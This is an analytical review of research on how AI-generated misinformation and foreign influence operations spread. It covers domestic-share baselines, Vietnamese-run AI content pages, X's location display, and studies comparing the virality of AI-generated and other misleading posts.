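Some operations don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but misses those that work by building relationships and joining communities. In one of Anthropic's cases, the Iranian opposition movement used Claude to imitate a real activist on Telegram. It used the model to analyse about 8,400 of the activist's posts and then to hold political conversations with contacts who, as far as Anthropic knows, didn't realise that AI was involved. The impersonating accounts also sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 people at once, a tiny reach, but those people had reason to trust the sender. No amplifier would appear in the data because the operators had taken over the activist's place in an existing network.

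### Producers who already have an audience

The operations whose posts travelled furthest usually had access to an audience before they posted anything. Sometimes independent people supplied that audience, as with Rally Forge. In other cases the producer owned a radio station, bought advertising, took over a popular page or already had a large following. The evidence supports the claim that a ready audience matters more than cheap production, but the audience doesn't have to come from an independent amplifier.

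A political leader who posts AI-generated images is the clearest example of a producer who already has an audience. When Trump shared the pictures of Taylor Swift's supposed supporters, he amplified images that other people had made. If his own staff had made them and he had posted them first, he would have been the producer, and the same post to the same followers would have involved no amplifier. A study that compared producers with amplifiers would credit the post's reach to amplifiers in the first case and to producers in the second.

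## Whether false content stays within one country's audience

On Twitter, where researchers have studied the question most closely, people mostly reshare posts from others in their own country. If AI-generated disinformation spreads the same way, a foreign producer should struggle to reach the public without a local amplifier. But a producer in Hanoi can now use a model to write fluent Dutch and publish the result on a page that claims to be Dutch. When people in the Netherlands share it, the post will appear in the data as domestic content.

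### How researchers place an account in a country

Studies of Twitter usually rely on the location field in a user's profile to locate users, but people can type anything there. For *The Geography of Information Diffusion in Online Discourse on Europe and Migration*, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024) collected 32.5 million tweets from April to June 2021. About 60% of the users had filled in the field. Leonardelli and Tonelli compared the entries with lists of countries and large cities, and could locate 38% of all users.

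They also checked 370 entries by hand. The method had missed a country in about 12% of them and chosen the wrong one in 1.6%. For example, it put the Colombian city of Cartagena de Indias in India.

To classify a retweet as domestic or cross-border, researchers need to know the country of both the original account and the one retweeting it. Leonardelli and Tonelli could identify both for 5.1 million retweets, or 12% of their data. People who leave the location field blank may share differently from people who fill it in.

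A hand check can show that the method read an entry correctly, but not that the entry was true. The method's mistakes and users' lies also push the results in opposite directions. If the method wrongly places a Dutch woman in Germany, her retweets of Dutch posts will seem to cross a border, which lowers the domestic share. If a man in Hanoi claims to live in Utrecht, Dutch retweets of his posts will look domestic, which raises the share.

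### Why a domestic share needs a baseline

Suppose a platform has 70% of its users in one country and 30% in another, and everyone chooses posts to reshare at random. Both the resharer and the original poster will be in the larger country 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and in the smaller one 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). So 58% of reshares will be domestic even though nobody prefers posts from their own country.

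For any number of countries, the baseline is

$$B = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of all reshares that people in country $i$ make, and $q_i$ is the share of all reshares that posts from country $i$ receive. In the example, both are 0.7 for the larger country and 0.3 for the smaller.

The baseline also differs between countries. If people reshared posts at random, 70% of reshares by people in the larger country would be domestic, compared with 30% in the smaller one. A low domestic share in a small country may therefore only mean that most posts come from elsewhere.

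Leonardelli and Tonelli found that 63% of the retweets they could classify stayed within one country. Their users were spread across many countries, with about 14% in the United States and 12% in Britain. Based on the country shares they report, random retweeting would have been only about 5% to 7% domestic, so the real figure was roughly ten times what chance would produce. If users had been split 70/30 between two countries, 63% would have been barely above chance.

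Language explains some of the gap, since few people outside Italy can read a tweet in Italian. Of the retweets that crossed a border, 67% were in English, 18% in Spanish and 6% in French. Retweets about migration were more likely to stay within a country than retweets about Europe in general, perhaps because migration is a subject of national politics.

These figures cover all tweets on the two subjects, true or false. Researchers have to measure misinformation separately to learn whether it differs from other tweets.

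### Misinformation that crossed borders

Much of the Covid-19 misinformation shared in Canada seems to have come from abroad. *Infodemic Pathways* (Bridgman, Merkley and colleagues, 2021) studied 187,088 active English-language Twitter accounts in Canada during 2020. When these accounts retweeted posts containing terms linked to Covid-19 misinformation, such as "plandemic", the original poster was in the United States 53% of the time and in Canada 7.5% of the time.

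However, Canadians retweeted Americans heavily on every subject. Of all the retweets the researchers could locate, 45% were of American accounts and 6.8% were of Canadian ones. The American share was only eight percentage points higher for misinformation than for everything else. Americans also outnumber Canadians by nearly nine to one, so a retweet ratio of about seven to one doesn't show that Canadians preferred American posts.

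Some of the retweets may have been corrections. When the researchers checked 500 tweets containing the terms, 44% were explicitly misinformation, 39% were about misinformation (including attempts to debunk it), and 17% were neither. They also cite earlier work that found little misinformation flowing from the United States during a Canadian election, possibly because Americans wrote little about the election, whereas the pandemic was news in both countries.

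*Global misinformation spillovers in the online vaccination debate before and during COVID-19* (Lenti, Kalimeri and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that misinformation crosses borders. The researchers collected 316 million tweets about vaccines in 18 languages, posted between October 2019 and March 2021, and compared users in 28 countries. In each country, they looked for communities where users retweeted each other and anti-vaccine posts were common.

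For each pair of countries, researchers divided the number of retweets between the two anti-vaccine communities by the number of possible pairs of users, then did the same for everyone else. Links between the anti-vaccine communities were generally much denser than links between other users, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

Part of this difference could come from group size. Suppose each of two countries has 2,000 users in its anti-vaccine community and 8,000 others, and everyone in the first country retweets one like-minded person in the second. The anti-vaccine users make 2,000 retweets out of 4 million possible pairs, and the others make 8,000 out of 64 million. The anti-vaccine links are four times as dense, even though everyone behaves the same way. Anti-vaccine communities contained 14% to 31% of users on average, depending on the period. In a typical country, size alone could therefore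 produce ratios of about two to six, but it can't easily explain ratios in the hundreds.

Even so, the vast majority of retweets in the vaccine debate stayed within one country. Anti-vaccine users were unusually international, but they still took part in their national debates.

American users were the source of 68% of the low-credibility links that people retweeted across borders, compared with 42% of retweets overall. The study's lists of low-credibility sites covered only four languages (English, French, Italian and Greek), which probably inflated the American share. That share fell from 74% in late 2020 to 55% in early 2021, after Twitter suspended many accounts following the attack on the US Capitol. Suspending accounts in one country therefore seems to have reduced the misinformation that reached other countries.

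### False claims about the war in Ukraine

A war gives people in many countries a reason to follow the same events. *Too Little, Too Late* (Shahi and Mejova, 2025) studied 500 tweets about Russia's invasion of Ukraine that fact-checkers had found false or partly false. The study captured 543,475 of their retweets between February 2022 and March 2023, about 62% of the total.

| Location given in profile | Share of original posters | Share of retweeters |
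|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 19.5% |
| Ukraine | 12% | 1.5% |
| Britain | 7% | 3.4% |
| France | 5% | 2.2% |
| Russia | 5% | 0.3% |

Shahi and Mejova could locate only half of the retweeters, and they don't say whether the percentages exclude the other half. Still, posts from accounts that claimed to be in Ukraine clearly had much of their audience in other countries, including the United States. Most of these posts were in English (36 out of 44), as were most posts from accounts in Russia (15 out of 20).

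The sample probably overrepresents false content that crossed borders. Most of the fact-checkers were Western and were unlikely to notice a false claim that circulated only among Russian speakers. Only one of the 500 tweets was in Russian. The locations are also unverified, and someone who wanted to be believed about the war had a reason to claim to be in Kyiv.

### Made abroad and shared at home

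In the Canadian and Ukrainian cases, misinformation crossed a border when someone reshared it. It can also cross before anyone reshares it, as the table shows.

| What happens | What reshare data show |
|---|---|
| Canadians reshare a post by a man in Ohio | A cross-border cascade |
| Dutch people reshare a post from a page that claims to be Dutch but whose managers are in Vietnam | A domestic cascade |
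| A Dutch woman downloads a clip made in Vietnam and uploads it herself, and other Dutch people reshare it | A domestic cascade |

Accurate locations would show that the page is run from Vietnam, but they wouldn't help with the clip, because the woman who uploaded it really is Dutch.

The Russian Internet Research Agency used the second method in 2016, when its staff posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the agency's posts appeared in the timelines of 1,496 American survey respondents between April and November 2016. The study counted every post that appeared in a timeline, whether or not the person noticed it.

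In this sample, 1% of users, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of exposures to the agency's posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. By comparison, the top 1% accounted for 24% of exposures to posts from national news media and 37% of those to posts from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents.

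In the last month of the campaign, respondents were exposed to an average of about four Russian posts a day, though the median was zero. The daily averages were 106 for posts from national news media and 35 for posts from politicians.

Most people who saw the posts didn't follow the accounts that wrote them. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures to foreign campaigns' posts came through retweets, mainly by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed. The agency produced the posts in Russia, but if the people who retweeted them were mostly American, a researcher who trusted the location fields would have recorded Americans retweeting other Americans.

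This supports the view that a foreign producer needs local amplifiers. It also shows that a high domestic share is poor evidence that false content comes from within the country.

### Foreign-run pages that publish AI-generated stories

A foreign producer can now use a language model to pose as a local in languages that few propagandists or content farmers would have bothered to learn.

The largest documented case involves Dutch-language content. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) describes an investigation by Belgian and Dutch journalists and fact-checkers, who found more than 750 Facebook pages that published AI-generated stories for Belgian and Dutch readers. A Vietnamese company called BeeUp appears to run many of them. The pages published almost a million posts in two years, including false reports that the Dutch king and the Belgian cyclist Eddy Merckx had died. Some also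 posted about politics.

A million posts in two years averages less than two a day per page, so individual pages might not look unusual. The total also includes harmless fiction about families and gossip about soap operas, and it doesn't measure how many people saw the posts.

Investigators have found similar operations elsewhere:

- Lead Stories identified at least 300 pages that targeted Americans, and fact-checkers found others in Swedish, Polish and Hungarian.
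- Paquet and Bridgman (2026) traced 340 Facebook pages, largely run from Vietnam, that used AI-fabricated stories to earn advertising money from readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Europe.
- ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes 128 Facebook pages and groups run from Sri Lanka. They posted anti-migrant material for British users, much of it AI-generated, and had more than 1.6 million followers in total.
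- In New Zealand, a page called Northern Ocean published false stories and AI-generated pictures of politicians. Lee (2026), in *Foreign-linked disinformation page targets NZ politics*, used Facebook's own information about the page to place its operators in Vietnam.

Some producers build an audience before moving into politics. According to the news agency AFP, pages run from Vietnam, with names like "Swimming Secrets", began in mid-2025 by imitating Australian sports fans. Several gained tens of thousands of followers and then switched entirely to Australian politics, linking to websites full of AI-generated articles and advertisements.

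These producers can gather Australian followers without an Australian politician or journalist noticing them first. That counts against the prediction that a foreign post will stay obscure until someone prominent in the country picks it up. But follower totals are weak evidence of reach. One person may follow ten of the Sri Lankan pages, some followers may not be in Britain, and many may never see a post. The most popular post from that network had almost 23,000 shares, so British users, or whoever else followed the pages, may have done much to spread it.

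AI did not create this business. Lead Stories was already writing about Vietnamese spam networks in 2021, and one of the largest deceptive networks on Facebook during the 2020 US election was a profit-seeking group in Kosovo. AI probably helps such producers publish more, and in more languages. To show that it also helps them reach more people, researchers would need audience figures from before and after the producers adopted it.

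Investigators can also be too quick to blame foreigners. The Dutch organisation JfP found that a few administrators controlled hundreds of Facebook pages that targeted Dutch users and sent them to about seventy websites. Some of the operation was run from Groningen, in the Netherlands.

When advertisers don't disclose their location, it can be unclear whether their content crosses a border. During Canada's 2025 election, a network of Facebook pages paid to show Canadians false and deepfaked political content. Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues found in *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* that nearly 40% of the advertisers had disclosed no location and none claimed to be in Canada.

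### What X's location display revealed

On 22 November 2025, X began to show the country or region where it believes each account operates, based on the internet addresses the account uses. Within hours, people noticed that some popular accounts supporting Donald Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement appeared to be outside the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had found supposedly American accounts in Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa. These accounts were among the leading spreaders of some false claims, such as one that Democrats had bribed the moderators of a 2024 presidential debate.

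The operators' motives are less clear than their locations. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S.* (2025) suggested that some operators may have wanted the share of revenue that X pays to large accounts.

The best evidence on ordinary accounts comes from Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*. They started with 261,250 accounts that claimed to be in the United States and whose profiles mentioned American politics. They selected 4,100 that X placed abroad and compared them with 4,100 that X placed in the United States.

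The 4,100 accounts equal about 1.6% of the starting group, but the researchers warn that their sample can't show how common such accounts are on X. X placed 1,079 of them in Europe, 1,069 in Asia and 915 in Africa. Before the display appeared, they posted more misleading content than the comparison group, and more about scams and cryptocurrency. They didn't lean further left or right than that group. The prominent MAGA accounts in the news were therefore not representative of the whole group, which included many people who seemed to be after money.

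After the display appeared, posting by the accounts abroad fell 13.1% relative to the comparison group. It fell most among accounts in Africa (29.2%) and Asia (24.4%) and hardly changed in Europe. Chuai and colleagues think many accounts in Europe may belong to Americans who had moved there and had nothing to hide.

The average number of reposts and replies per post didn't change measurably. Readers may not care where an account is, but many probably never found out, because X shows the location on the account's profile page and not beside its posts.

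X's locations can be wrong too. A virtual private network (VPN) can make an operator in Lagos appear to be in the United States, though X flags some accounts that may be using one. X's head of product said soon after the launch that the data were "not 100%" (Fortune, 2025), and X removed the information about where people had created their accounts. Renée DiResta cautioned that most influencers in American politics are still real people in the United States (Michigan Public, 2025).

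Chuai and colleagues found that thousands of accounts gave a location that X's data contradicted, which is a problem for every study that relies on profiles to locate accounts. They didn't measure whether the accounts they studied used AI, or how many people saw the posts.

### How a rising domestic share could mislead

Suppose people in the Netherlands reshare false posts 1,000 times, and 900 of those reshares are of posts from accounts that say they are Dutch. A researcher who uses profile locations will report a domestic share of 90%. If 300 of those 900 reshares were of posts on pages run from Vietnam, only 60% of all the reshares were of posts made in the Netherlands.

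Suppose the operators of those pages used to write in English under their real location, and Dutch users reshared their posts just as often. The same researcher would have reported 60% then and 90% now. Easier translation can therefore make false content look more domestic even when its producers and the number of people who reshare it haven't changed.

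## Whether AI-generated posts spread further than others

If amplifiers limit reach, an AI-generated post should spread no further than a human-made post that makes the same claim to the same followers. Researchers who have compared the two have found mixed results. AI-generated misinformation got more views and likes than other misinformation on X, but AI-generated election images got fewer likes than other election images on Instagram. An older dispute over true and false news shows how much such results depend on which posts a researcher compares.

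### True and false stories on Twitter

Vosoughi and colleagues studied about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people. To find them, they looked for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites. They then collected the tweet each reply was answering and all its retweets, and used the fact-checkers' verdicts to sort the stories into true, false and mixed.

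False stories spread further than true ones by every measure. Cascades of true stories rarely involved more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false ones involved between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. A false story was also 70% more likely to be retweeted, after the researchers controlled for the original poster's follower count, activity, account age and verified status. People who spread false stories had fewer followers than people who spread true ones, so larger initial audiences can't explain the difference.

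Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that false stories spread further than true ones partly because they were more novel. They compared both kinds of stories with tweets that users had been exposed to in the previous 60 days, and found that the false stories resembled those tweets less than the true ones did. Replies to false stories also expressed more surprise and disgust.

Fact-checkers may pick stories that are already spreading unusually well, which could distort the comparison. The researchers therefore had three students check another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had investigated, and the results were nearly identical.

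False stories had bigger cascades, but true stories were more likely to have over 1,000 separate cascades, so cascade size alone doesn't show which kind more people saw.

### Cascades of the same size

Larger cascades are usually deeper and broader, whatever they contain. Suppose that small cascades have a depth of 2 and large ones a depth of 6, for true and false stories alike. If 10% of true cascades and 50% of false ones are large, the average depth is 2.4 for true stories and 4 for false ones. A researcher might conclude that false stories pass through longer chains of people, even though true and false cascades of the same size have the same depth.

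Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared true and false cascades from the Twitter data, matched by size. After this matching, the differences in depth, breadth and structural virality almost entirely disappeared.

Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, uses simple models of spreading to explain how this can happen. In a simplified version of one, each account that shares a post has a probability $p$ of bringing in a resharer. If it succeeds it tries again, and it stops at the first failure. A cascade of three accounts can then form in two ways:

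- In a star, the first account succeeds twice and then fails, and the other two accounts fail immediately.
- In a chain, the first account succeeds once and then fails, the second does the same, and the third fails immediately.

Both take two successes and three failures, so both have the same probability:

$$p^2(1-p)^3$$

Half of all three-account cascades will therefore be stars, whatever the value of $p$. If a post becomes more infectious and $p$ doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance that a cascade reaches at least three accounts rises from about 7% to 26%, but the mix of shapes at any given size stays the same.

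When Juul and Ugander applied size matching to the Twitter cascades of news, videos, images and petitions that Goel and colleagues had collected, the differences in shape persisted.

The finding that false stories have bigger cascades also still holds. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander argues that demoting accounts with many followers would slow true stories as much as false ones, and that platforms should try to make people less likely to share false stories. The result also suggests that, among cascades of equal size, false stories depended on large amplifiers about as much as true ones did.

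### AI-generated posts with Community Notes

Most studies of AI-generated posts compare likes, reshares or views instead of cascades. Several take their sample from Community Notes, a system in which volunteers on X write notes on posts they consider misleading. X shows a note to everyone only if raters with differing viewpoints agree it is helpful. *The spread of synthetic media on X* (Corsi, Marino and Wong, 2024) used posts with notes from December 2022 to September 2023 to study how common AI-generated media were.

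In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) built a much larger dataset called CONVEX. They started with 1.8 million notes flagging posts as misleading, written between January 2021 and January 2026. They kept those that mentioned an image or video and whose posts were still online, which left 66,135 note-post pairs for images and 86,131 for videos. They used keywords and an AI model to sort the posts into three categories: miscaptioned (real media with a false context), edited and AI-generated. AI-generated content made up 16.3% of the image set and 12.8% of the video set.

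The researchers added up each post's likes, retweets and replies, and called it viral if the total was in the top 1% for that month among posts of the same type (image or video). They then calculated a "virality share" for each category $c$ in each month $m$:

$$V(c,m) = \frac{P(c \mid \text{viral}, m)}{P(c \mid m)}$$

A category's virality share is its share of viral posts divided by its share of all posts in the data. If AI-generated images make up 16% of posts and 25% of viral posts, their virality share is 25/16, or about 1.56. A score of 1 means a category is as common among viral posts as among all posts.

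| Category | Average virality share, images | Average virality share, videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Miscaptioned | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Because 1% of posts count as viral by definition, a score of 1.56 means that about 1.56% of AI-generated images went viral, compared with 0.91% of miscaptioned ones. AI-generated images were about 1.7 times as likely to go viral as miscaptioned ones, but more than 98% of them did not go viral.

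Each monthly score is based on few posts. The image set has roughly 2,000 entries a month, of which only about 20 are viral. If 16% of entries are AI-generated, we would expect about three in the top 20 by chance, and five would be enough for a score of 1.56. Chrysidis and colleagues acknowledge that the scores vary a lot from month to month, but AI-generated content was overrepresented in most months, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

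CONVEX also includes posts whose notes X never displayed. Raters agreed on the helpfulness of at least one note for only 28% to 36% of posts, depending on the category. Many of the other posts may be misleading, but often the only evidence is one volunteer's opinion.

### More likes than reshares

AI-generated posts in CONVEX attracted likes more than discussion. To measure this, Chrysidis and colleagues took the logarithm of each post's retweets, replies and likes, and worked out how many standard deviations each was above or below the month's average. They combined the three results ($z_{\text{rt}}$, $z_{\text{rp}}$ and $z_{\text{f}}$) into an engagement index:

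$$E = z_{\text{rt}} + z_{\text{rp}} - 2z_{\text{f}}$$

AI-generated posts typically scored lower than miscaptioned ones, but a post can score low even with more retweets than average if its likes are further above average. For example, a post that is half a standard deviation above average on both retweets and replies, and one standard deviation above average on likes, scores 0.5 + 0.5 − (2 × 1) = −1.

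Likes are weaker evidence of amplification than reshares, although a ranking algorithm may show a post with many likes to more people. A high virality share for AI-generated images therefore doesn't show that amplifiers were unusually eager to reshare them.

AI-generated posts also went longer without a note. The median AI-generated video got its first note after 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for miscaptioned videos, and the gap for images was similar. This delay is unlikely to explain much of the difference in virality. Later notes could help a post spread, since people who saw a note in X's early tests were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading tweet. But a later study that Chrysidis and colleagues cite found no significant drop in engagement after X introduced notes everywhere, probably because notes arrive too late.

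### What happens after controlling for account and topic

AI-generated posts may spread further because of who posts them or what they are about. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, tried to separate these influences. They used 82,076 posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025, each with at least one note that raters had found helpful. An AI model classified 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) as AI-generated, based on the text of their notes.

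AI-generated posts came from smaller accounts, averaging about 596,000 followers compared with 882,000 for other misleading posts. A larger share were about entertainment (19% compared with 10%), and a smaller share were about politics or health. They were also more likely to include an image or video and less likely to be believable.

The researchers used a statistical model to compare posts while holding these characteristics constant:

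$$\log \mathbb{E}[Y_i] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \text{AI}_i + \text{controls}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the number of views, likes or reposts that post $i$ received, and $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if the post is AI-generated and 0 otherwise. The percentage difference associated with AI is $e^{\beta_1} - 1$. For views, $\beta_1$ was 0.116, so AI-generated posts were associated with about 12% more views.

| Measure | AI-generated posts compared with other misleading posts | After controls |
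|---|---|---|
| Views | 40% more | 12% more |
| Likes | 48% more | 19% more |
| Reposts | 17% more | 16% more |

Most of AI-generated posts' advantage in views and likes disappears once account, topic and format are held constant. Before these controls, AI-generated posts had a much larger lead in likes than in reposts, as in CONVEX. They also had about 17% fewer reposts per view than other posts (1.17/1.40 is about 0.83). With the controls, the two groups had roughly the same number of reposts per view. AI-generated posts may therefore attract likes largely because of their subjects and formats.

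Posts in this dataset received about seven likes for every repost. If CONVEX is similar, its virality scores, which add up likes, retweets and replies, mostly measure likes. A score based on retweets alone might put AI-generated images closer to the other categories.

Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that AI-generated misinformation is significantly more likely to go viral. But their model estimates average counts, and a few extremely popular posts can raise an average even if the typical post is no more popular. The averages are more useful for estimating AI's share of total views. AI-generated posts were 7.3% of the sample and averaged 40% more views than the other posts, so they accounted for about 10% of all views.

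### Election images on Instagram

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Meme Is the Message*, found the opposite on Instagram. They collected 239,526 images from posts about the US presidential election between 5 April and 9 August 2024. They identified 5.2% of the images as AI-generated using an OpenAI detection tool, and 10% as memes using a language model.

After controlling for follower count and subject, AI-generated images had fewer likes and comments than other images, while memes had more. Follower count was the strongest predictor of both, which fits the view that a post's reach is limited by who amplifies it.

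AI-generated memes did better than the separate results for AI and memes would predict. Chang and colleagues call this a synergy, but it can occur even if memes made with AI do worse than memes made without it. Suppose being AI-generated lowers an image's engagement score by 0.10, being a meme raises it by 0.30, and being both adds a further 0.05. An AI-generated meme then scores 0.25 above an ordinary image, less than the 0.30 for a meme made without AI. If being both added 0.15 instead, the AI-generated meme would score 0.35 above an ordinary image, more than the meme made without AI.

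Chang and colleagues argue that generative AI is mainly a tool for producing content, and that the content's spread still depends on people choosing images and fitting them to a joke or story others recognise. Their data are consistent with this, but they didn't measure views or reshares. They also warn that popular accounts may use AI more often, which would make it harder to compare the spread of AI-generated posts with that of other posts.

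### Reposted images on Reddit

*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) covers 5,660 posts in five Reddit communities, including r/politics, r/conspiracy and r/deepfakes. The researchers used automated classifiers to label posts as misinformation, AI-generated, both or neither. They grouped posts that shared the same image into 1,804 cascades.

| Label | Average score per post (based on votes) | Average posts per cascade |
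|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6,321 | 2.3 |
| AI-generated only | 1,809 | 5.1 |
| Misinformation only | 35,567 | 2.6 |
| Both | 22,991 | 27.0 |

Posts labelled AI-generated had lower scores, whether or not they were labelled misinformation. But cascades labelled as both AI-generated and misinformation were about ten times the size of those labelled only as misinformation. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that AI makes misinformation spread faster and further.

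The labels could have produced much of that result. The misinformation classifier labelled posts by their titles, and people who repost an image often give it a new one. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers labelled a cascade whose posts had different labels. If one flagged title was enough to label the whole cascade as misinformation, larger cascades had more chances to be flagged. If the classifier wrongly flags one accurate title in five, a cascade of two accurate posts has a 36% chance of containing at least one wrongly flagged title, and a cascade of 27 has a 99.8% chance.

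The evidence on speed is mixed too. Cascades labelled as both reached their peak reposting rate sooner than the others, but took an average of 58 days to get their first repost, compared with about five days for cascades with neither label.

The depth figures add no information beyond the size figures. Reddit often doesn't record where a repost came from, so the researchers linked each repost of unknown origin to the one before it in time. This turns most cascades into chains, and average depth in every category is exactly one less than average size. The cascades seldom left the community where they began. Those labelled as both appeared in an average of 1.1 communities, so many of the reposts may have been shown to the same people.

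### Why the studies disagree

The posts with helpful notes that Drolsbach and colleagues studied averaged about 2 million views. Volunteers can only write notes on posts they have seen, and they may not bother with a post that few others have seen. A sample of posts with notes therefore leaves out most posts that failed to spread, which can reverse a comparison between the reach of AI-generated posts and others, as the following invented example shows.

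| | Miscaptioned images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a large audience | 100, with 1 million views each | 20, with 1.4 million views each |
| Other posts | 9,900, with 1,000 views each | 9,980, with 1,000 views each |
| Average views, posts with a large audience | 1,000,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Average views, all posts | 10,990 | 3,798 |

If volunteers write notes only on posts with a large audience, a researcher who studies the posts with notes will find that AI-generated images get 40% more views than other images. Across all posts, AI-generated images get about a third as many views as other images. The 40% figure is accurate for posts that have already become popular, but it doesn't describe a typical AI-generated post.

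Vosoughi and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by checking a second sample that didn't depend on fact-checkers. Neither study of posts with notes includes such a check. Chen and colleagues' sample was better suited to one, because they collected election posts on X by keyword, whether or not the posts had notes. But they didn't test whether AI-generated images got more engagement than other images.

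The comparison groups differ as well. The two studies of posts with notes compared AI-generated misinformation with other misinformation. Chang and colleagues compared AI-generated images, whether misleading or not, with all other election images, including news photographs. Both results could be true of the same platform. For example, AI-generated election images might average 200 likes, fewer than the 300 for election images in general but more than the 150 for miscaptioned ones.

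Differences between accounts, subjects and formats could explain more of the disagreement. Chrysidis and colleagues analysed images and videos separately but didn't adjust for followers or topic, so their scores are closer to the uncontrolled figures from Drolsbach and colleagues. The Reddit averages aren't adjusted for community size, although a post in r/politics has far more potential viewers than one in a small group. Format can also have opposite effects on different measures. In the data from Drolsbach and colleagues, posts with images had 30% more reposts than posts without media, but fewer views.

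The studies also cover different periods. Chang and colleagues' data end in August 2024, while CONVEX runs to January 2026 and includes posts made with much better image and video generators.

None of the four studies compares posts that make the same claim to the same followers. Drolsbach and colleagues come closest. They still find a 12% difference in views after applying their controls, which is weak evidence against the prediction that AI makes no difference. An advantage of that size would matter much less than a tenfold increase in output, unless the extra posts drew very few views.

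## Whether share counts capture what people see

Reshares are a good guide to a post's audience only if most people see the post through a reshare and the data show who passed it to whom. On many platforms, neither is true. X and Bluesky credit every reshare to the original poster, recommendation feeds show people posts that nobody has reshared, and advertisers buy views directly. Researchers can instead start from views, as Science Feedback did in two large measurements in Europe.

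### Who gets the credit for a reshare

In *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, DeVerna and colleagues tested how much crediting the original poster changes the ranking of influential accounts. They used 10,000 retweet cascades that began in the week before the 2022 US midterm elections and 4,710 repost cascades from Bluesky in March 2024.

For each resharer, their method picks a likely source from the accounts that had already posted or reshared the message. It assumes that people are more likely to get a post from an account with many followers, or from one that shared it recently. The probability that resharer $i$ got the post from account $j$ is

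$$p_{ij} = \gamma \frac{F_j}{\sum_k F_k} + (1-\gamma) \frac{\Delta_{ij}^{-\alpha}}{\sum_k \Delta_{ik}^{-\alpha}}$$

Here $F_j$ is account $j$'s follower count, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the time between $j$'s post and $i$'s reshare, and the sums run over every earlier account in the cascade. A higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to followers, and a higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to the most recent shares.

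Suppose the woman in the dam example (80 followers) posts the clip at 12:00, the radio presenter (30,000 followers) reshares it at 12:10, and a neighbour with 50 followers reshares it at 12:20. A listener reshares it at 12:21. If we consider only follower counts, the presenter is over 99% likely to be the listener's source. If we consider only recency, with $\alpha = 2$, the neighbour is 99% likely to be the source. When we combine the two, the presenter's chance is about 75% if $\gamma$ is 0.75 and about 26% if $\gamma$ is 0.25. The platform's data doesn't show which value of $\gamma$ is right.

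DeVerna and colleagues tried nine combinations of $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ and generated 100 versions of each network. They compared each account's influence rank in these versions with its rank in the platform's own data. The correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) was between 0.45 and 0.61 on Bluesky and between 0.19 and 0.33 on Twitter.

Part of this change was inevitable because the Twitter data contain 128,930 users but only 10,000 original posts. At least 92% of users therefore have an influence score of zero before reconstruction, and any method that credits people for passing posts on will reorder them.

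The lists of top accounts also changed a great deal. For one combination of settings, the overlap between lists (the number of accounts on both divided by the number on either) was at most about 33% on Bluesky and as low as 10% on Twitter. For two lists of the same length, 33% means they share half their names, and 10% means they share fewer than one in five. A researcher who looks for superspreaders in unreconstructed data may therefore miss many of the amplifiers.

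How researchers reconstruct cascades also affects what they conclude about the cascades' shape. DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt 28,062 cascades from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's study of true and false news on Twitter. In cascades of about 100 accounts or more, fewer than a fifth of the links in the old and new trees appeared in both. Changing the method also changed the overall pattern of depth, breadth or structural virality in 122 of 135 comparisons.

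Vosoughi and colleagues assumed in their method that nobody reshares a post from an account they don't follow. That was more plausible before 2016, when Twitter made its algorithmic feed the default, than it is now. But DeVerna and colleagues don't claim their own method is more accurate, because they had no record of the true paths to check it against. Cascade size is safer to use than depth because it requires only a count of the people who reshared.

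### When a claim starts again from a new post

Crediting every reshare to the original poster can exaggerate that person's influence, but share data can also hide their influence when people upload a copy instead of resharing. In *Reverse Influence*, Bastos, Vinhas and colleagues give examples from Brazil's 2022 presidential run-off between Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. They collected 509,219 public Facebook posts with images from October 2022. Of the 100 images that appeared in the most posts, 27 supported false or misleading narratives, and all 27 circulated among pages and groups that backed Bolsonaro.

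An image calling Lula a thief first appeared on a page run by Bolsonaro activists, where it got only 20 interactions. A candidate for Congress and a sitting member of Congress later posted it themselves, and it drew thousands. Cascade data would show one failed post by activists and two successful posts by politicians, with no link between them.

Bastos and colleagues argue that many researchers wrongly picture disinformation as moving in a line, usually from political elites to the public. They call it "reverse influence" when politicians adopt material from their supporters, polish it and send it back to a larger audience. They would track what appears in supporters' communities before politicians and influencers use it, rather than trace each step of a cascade.

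The examples show that this happens, but the paper doesn't count how many of the images took this route. Its timestamps also cover only public pages, public groups and verified profiles, so an image that seems to start with activists could have come from a private WhatsApp group or a politician's staff.
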